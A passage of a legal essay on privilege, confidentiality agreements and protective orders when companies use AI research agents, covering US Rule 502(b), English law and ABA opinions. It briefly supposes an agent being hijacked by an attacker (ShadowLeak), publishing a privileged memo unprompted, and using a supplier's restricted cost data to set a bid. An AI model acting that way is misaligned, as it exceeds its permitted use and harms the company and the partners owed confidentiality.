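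Requirements to delete documents may also conflict with pressure to keep records. In a memo on 3 December 2026, the US Justice Department told prosecutors to consider whether a company's records can reliably show what people told its AI to do and what the AI did. Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, reports that the department asks companies to justify arrangements under which an AI provider stores nothing. The memo creates no new legal duties. A company can often meet both demands by having the provider delete the text while keeping its own log of instructions and files opened.

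### When privileged documents leak

Suppose the agent used the lawyer's memo without the pump maker losing privilege, and the memo then leaked. Under US law, the company's chances of keeping the memo out of evidence depend on how it leaked and what the company did before and after the leak.

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 502(b), a company that discloses a privileged document in a federal proceeding or to a federal agency keeps its privilege if the disclosure was inadvertent, the company had taken reasonable steps to prevent it, and the company promptly took reasonable steps to correct it. Once the company tells the other side about the mistake, federal procedure requires the recipient to return, set aside or destroy the document, and not to use it until the court has ruled.

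The official notes to the rule mention factors such as the number of documents, the time available to review them and whether the company had an efficient system for managing its records. A company that used advanced software to look for privileged documents may have done enough. It doesn't have to review everything again after handing it over, but it must follow up obvious signs of a mistake. Courts can lose patience with late corrections. Law360's *'Lessons Learned': 9th Circ. Judge Doubts Uber Clawback Bid* reports that an appeals judge, speaking at a hearing rather than in a ruling, questioned Uber's attempt to recover 42 documents it had handed over by accident and suggested that the case might serve as "an example of lessons learned".

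Rule 502(b) would apply if an agent included the memo in the documents the company hands over in a federal lawsuit. It would not apply directly if the agent posted the memo on a public website or sent it to an attacker, so the company would have to rely on state law or older federal case law. To decide whether an accidental leak ends the privilege, most courts weigh the company's precautions, the size of the leak and the speed of the response, much as they would under Rule 502(b). But some have held that any disclosure ends the privilege, and others have held that only deliberate disclosure does.

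Stolen documents usually stay privileged if their owner took reasonable care to protect them. In 1979, a federal judge in Minnesota held that a company kept its privilege in papers that a former employee had taken and given to the government. After hackers put internal emails from Ashley Madison's owner online in 2015, a judge barred customers suing the company from using its lawyers' emails, even though the emails were public.

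Companies can lose legal privilege by handling documents carelessly. In a 1981 case in Illinois, the plaintiffs searched a company's rubbish for two years and found drafts of letters to its lawyer. The judge held that the drafts were no longer privileged, because the company could have shredded them. Two judges disagreed in a 2017 case in Virginia, where an insurer's investigator had put a claims file in an online folder without a password and opposing lawyers found the link in an old email. A magistrate judge compared this to leaving the file on a public bench and held that the privilege was lost. The district judge reversed the decision, noting that a stranger could hardly have guessed the folder's long, random address.

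The table applies these rules to the pump maker's memo.

| How the memo leaks | Likely result | What the company should be able to show |
|---|---|---|
| The agent includes it in documents handed over in a federal lawsuit | Still privileged if the company meets Rule 502(b) | A sensible check before sending, and a prompt request for its return |
| An attacker hijacks the agent and takes it | Probably still privileged | Reasonable limits on the agent's access, and a prompt response |
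| The agent publishes it without being told to | Uncertain; depends on the court | Limits on publishing, and quick removal |
| An employee knowingly sends a report quoting it to a bank | Probably no longer privileged | That the employee had no authority to share the advice |

No court appears to have said what reasonable protection means for an AI agent. Judges would probably consider ordinary precautions such as separate storage for legal files, least-privilege access and logs that someone checks. An attack like ShadowLeak, which few companies could have detected, should count less against a company than one that succeeded because every employee's agent could read the legal department's mail. The forty-day delay in the earlier example might not defeat the company's claim either, since courts usually measure the response from when the owner discovers the disclosure. A company that knew about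 the leak for a month before asking for the memo back would have a weaker case.

Keeping the privilege does not undo the leak, because a trader who has read the memo still knows that a recall is likely. The privilege also protects the lawyer's communication, not the facts in it, so the injured patient could still use the engineers' test results to prove that the sensors were faulty.

### England and Wales

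English law gives broader protection to people preparing for litigation. It can cover documents that a client makes without a lawyer's direction, if litigation is reasonably in prospect and is the document's main purpose. An English court might therefore have accepted that Heppner prepared his reports for a protected purpose, but he would still have had to show that they were confidential.

In a decision about immigration lawyers' misuse of AI, Britain's Upper Tribunal remarked that putting client documents into a tool such as ChatGPT places them in the public domain and gives up privilege. It considered closed tools such as Microsoft Copilot free of this risk. The remark wasn't necessary to the decision and exaggerates how exposed ordinary chats are, but a lawyer would be unwise to ignore it.

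After a leak, English courts pay less attention than American ones to the owner's precautions. They mainly ask whether the document is still confidential and how the other side got it. In *Lord Ashburton v Pape* (1913), the Court of Appeal barred a man from using privileged letters he obtained through a trick. If a party accidentally lets its opponent inspect a privileged document during litigation, the opponent may use it only with the court's permission. The court is more likely to refuse if the mistake was obvious.

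If someone hijacked an agent and stole an English company's memo, the company could ask for an injunction against the thief and anyone who knowingly received the memo. The company would need to act before the memo spread, because a court can't restore confidentiality once the memo has been widely read.

### Lawyers' professional duties

A lawyer's duty of confidentiality is broader than privilege. It covers nearly everything the lawyer learns while representing a client, including facts that a court could force the client to reveal. A lawyer can therefore break professional rules by giving client information to an AI tool even if the client's privilege survives.

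In the United States, each state sets its own rules for lawyers, mostly based on a model from the American Bar Association (ABA). The model requires lawyers to make reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorised access to client information. Curl and Kshirsagar describe two ABA opinions that apply this duty to technology. Opinion 477R allows lawyers to send client information over the internet if they take reasonable precautions, which include checking their suppliers and sometimes discussing the risks with the client. Opinion 512, from 2024, extends this approach to generative AI. It says lawyers need a client's informed consent before they put the client's information into a tool that learns from its inputs, and that a standard sentence in the engagement letter isn't enough to obtain it.

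When a law firm connects a research agent to its files, the provider's promise not to train on the data covers only part of the firm's duty of confidentiality. A firm may act for two competitors, and an agent that searches all its files could use one client's secrets to answer a question about the other. The firm would need separate access for each client, as banks have for each deal. Lawyers must also supervise work they delegate, so they should check which files the agent can open before relying on its report.

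Lawyers have other duties after a leak. A 2018 ABA opinion requires them to tell current clients about a breach that probably involved important confidential information. Lawyers who receive a document that someone obviously sent by mistake must tell the sender. The model rule on misdirected documents does not cover stolen ones, which fall under other laws and court decisions.

These rules bind lawyers, not their clients. Curl and Kshirsagar point out that neither ABA opinion covers Heppner's situation, because he used Claude himself. They think lawyers should have to advise clients on how to use AI safely. A company's lawyers could start by telling executives not to ask a research agent about a dispute until a lawyer has set up the work.

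### Confidentiality agreements with clients and partners

Companies also promise secrecy by contract. The pump maker and its supplier would normally have signed a confidentiality agreement when they began talks. Such agreements usually set out who may see the information, what they may use it for and when they must return or destroy it. Many agreements predate research agents and don't mention AI.

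The agreement's wording determines whether an AI provider may receive the information. An agreement that allows disclosure to "contractors and service providers" who need the information and have a duty of confidentiality probably covers a provider under a business contract. One that names only employees, lawyers and accountants probably doesn't. A company could argue that using the provider isn't disclosure, since few people would say that storing a partner's file in Microsoft 365 breaches such an agreement. This argument is reasonable if the provider only processes text on the company's instructions, but it fails if an employee uses a personal account whose terms let the provider train on the data. *Tillman* also suggests that some judges will reject distinctions between uploading a file and letting an agent read it.

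The standard protective order of the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas leaves it unclear whether an AI provider may receive confidential material. The court's *Guidelines for Agreed Protective Orders* suggests allowing disclosure to the parties' "employees, agents, and representatives" and to independent suppliers of litigation services hired specifically for the case. "Agents" here means people or firms authorised to act for someone else, so the term doesn't cover AI agents. A company that bought ChatGPT for general office work didn't hire OpenAI specifically for a lawsuit. The optional AI paragraph partly fills this gap by setting conditions for using AI tools, but it doesn't list the provider as a recipient.

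Some protective orders require the AI provider itself to agree to them. Kilpatrick's *Protective Orders in the Age of Generative AI* quotes a Washington State order that bans loading documents into an AI tool if anyone who hasn't explicitly agreed to the order keeps rights to the data. A large provider is unlikely to sign a separate promise for each customer's lawsuit or business deal. In practice, the customer has to check whether the provider's standard terms, including how long it keeps backups, are consistent with what the customer has promised its partner.

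An agent can also break an agreement without any data leaving the company. Suppose the supplier gives the pump maker its production costs on the condition that they be used only to evaluate the purchase. The talks fail, but the cost figures stay in a shared folder. Six months later, one of the pump maker's buyers asks the agent how much to offer for next year's sensors. The agent finds that each one costs the supplier €3.10 to make and recommends offering €3.40. The buyer may not even know where the number came from, but the company has used the supplier's secret in a way it had promised not to.

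Deleting a partner's original file may not satisfy a confidentiality agreement, because many of these agreements also cover notes and summaries based on the information. An agent may have copied a figure from the file into a report or its stored memory. It is easier to keep the partner's documents in a separate folder, give access only to an agent working on that deal, and delete the agent's reports and memory along with the documents when the talks end.

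New confidentiality agreements can name the AI services each partner may use, ban training on shared data, require the same protection from search suppliers, and specify whether a provider's routine backups may outlast the deadline for destroying documents. A partner with very sensitive information may refuse to allow AI at all. The company then has to keep that partner's files out of every mailbox and folder connected to an AI service, which is difficult if the partner sends them by email.
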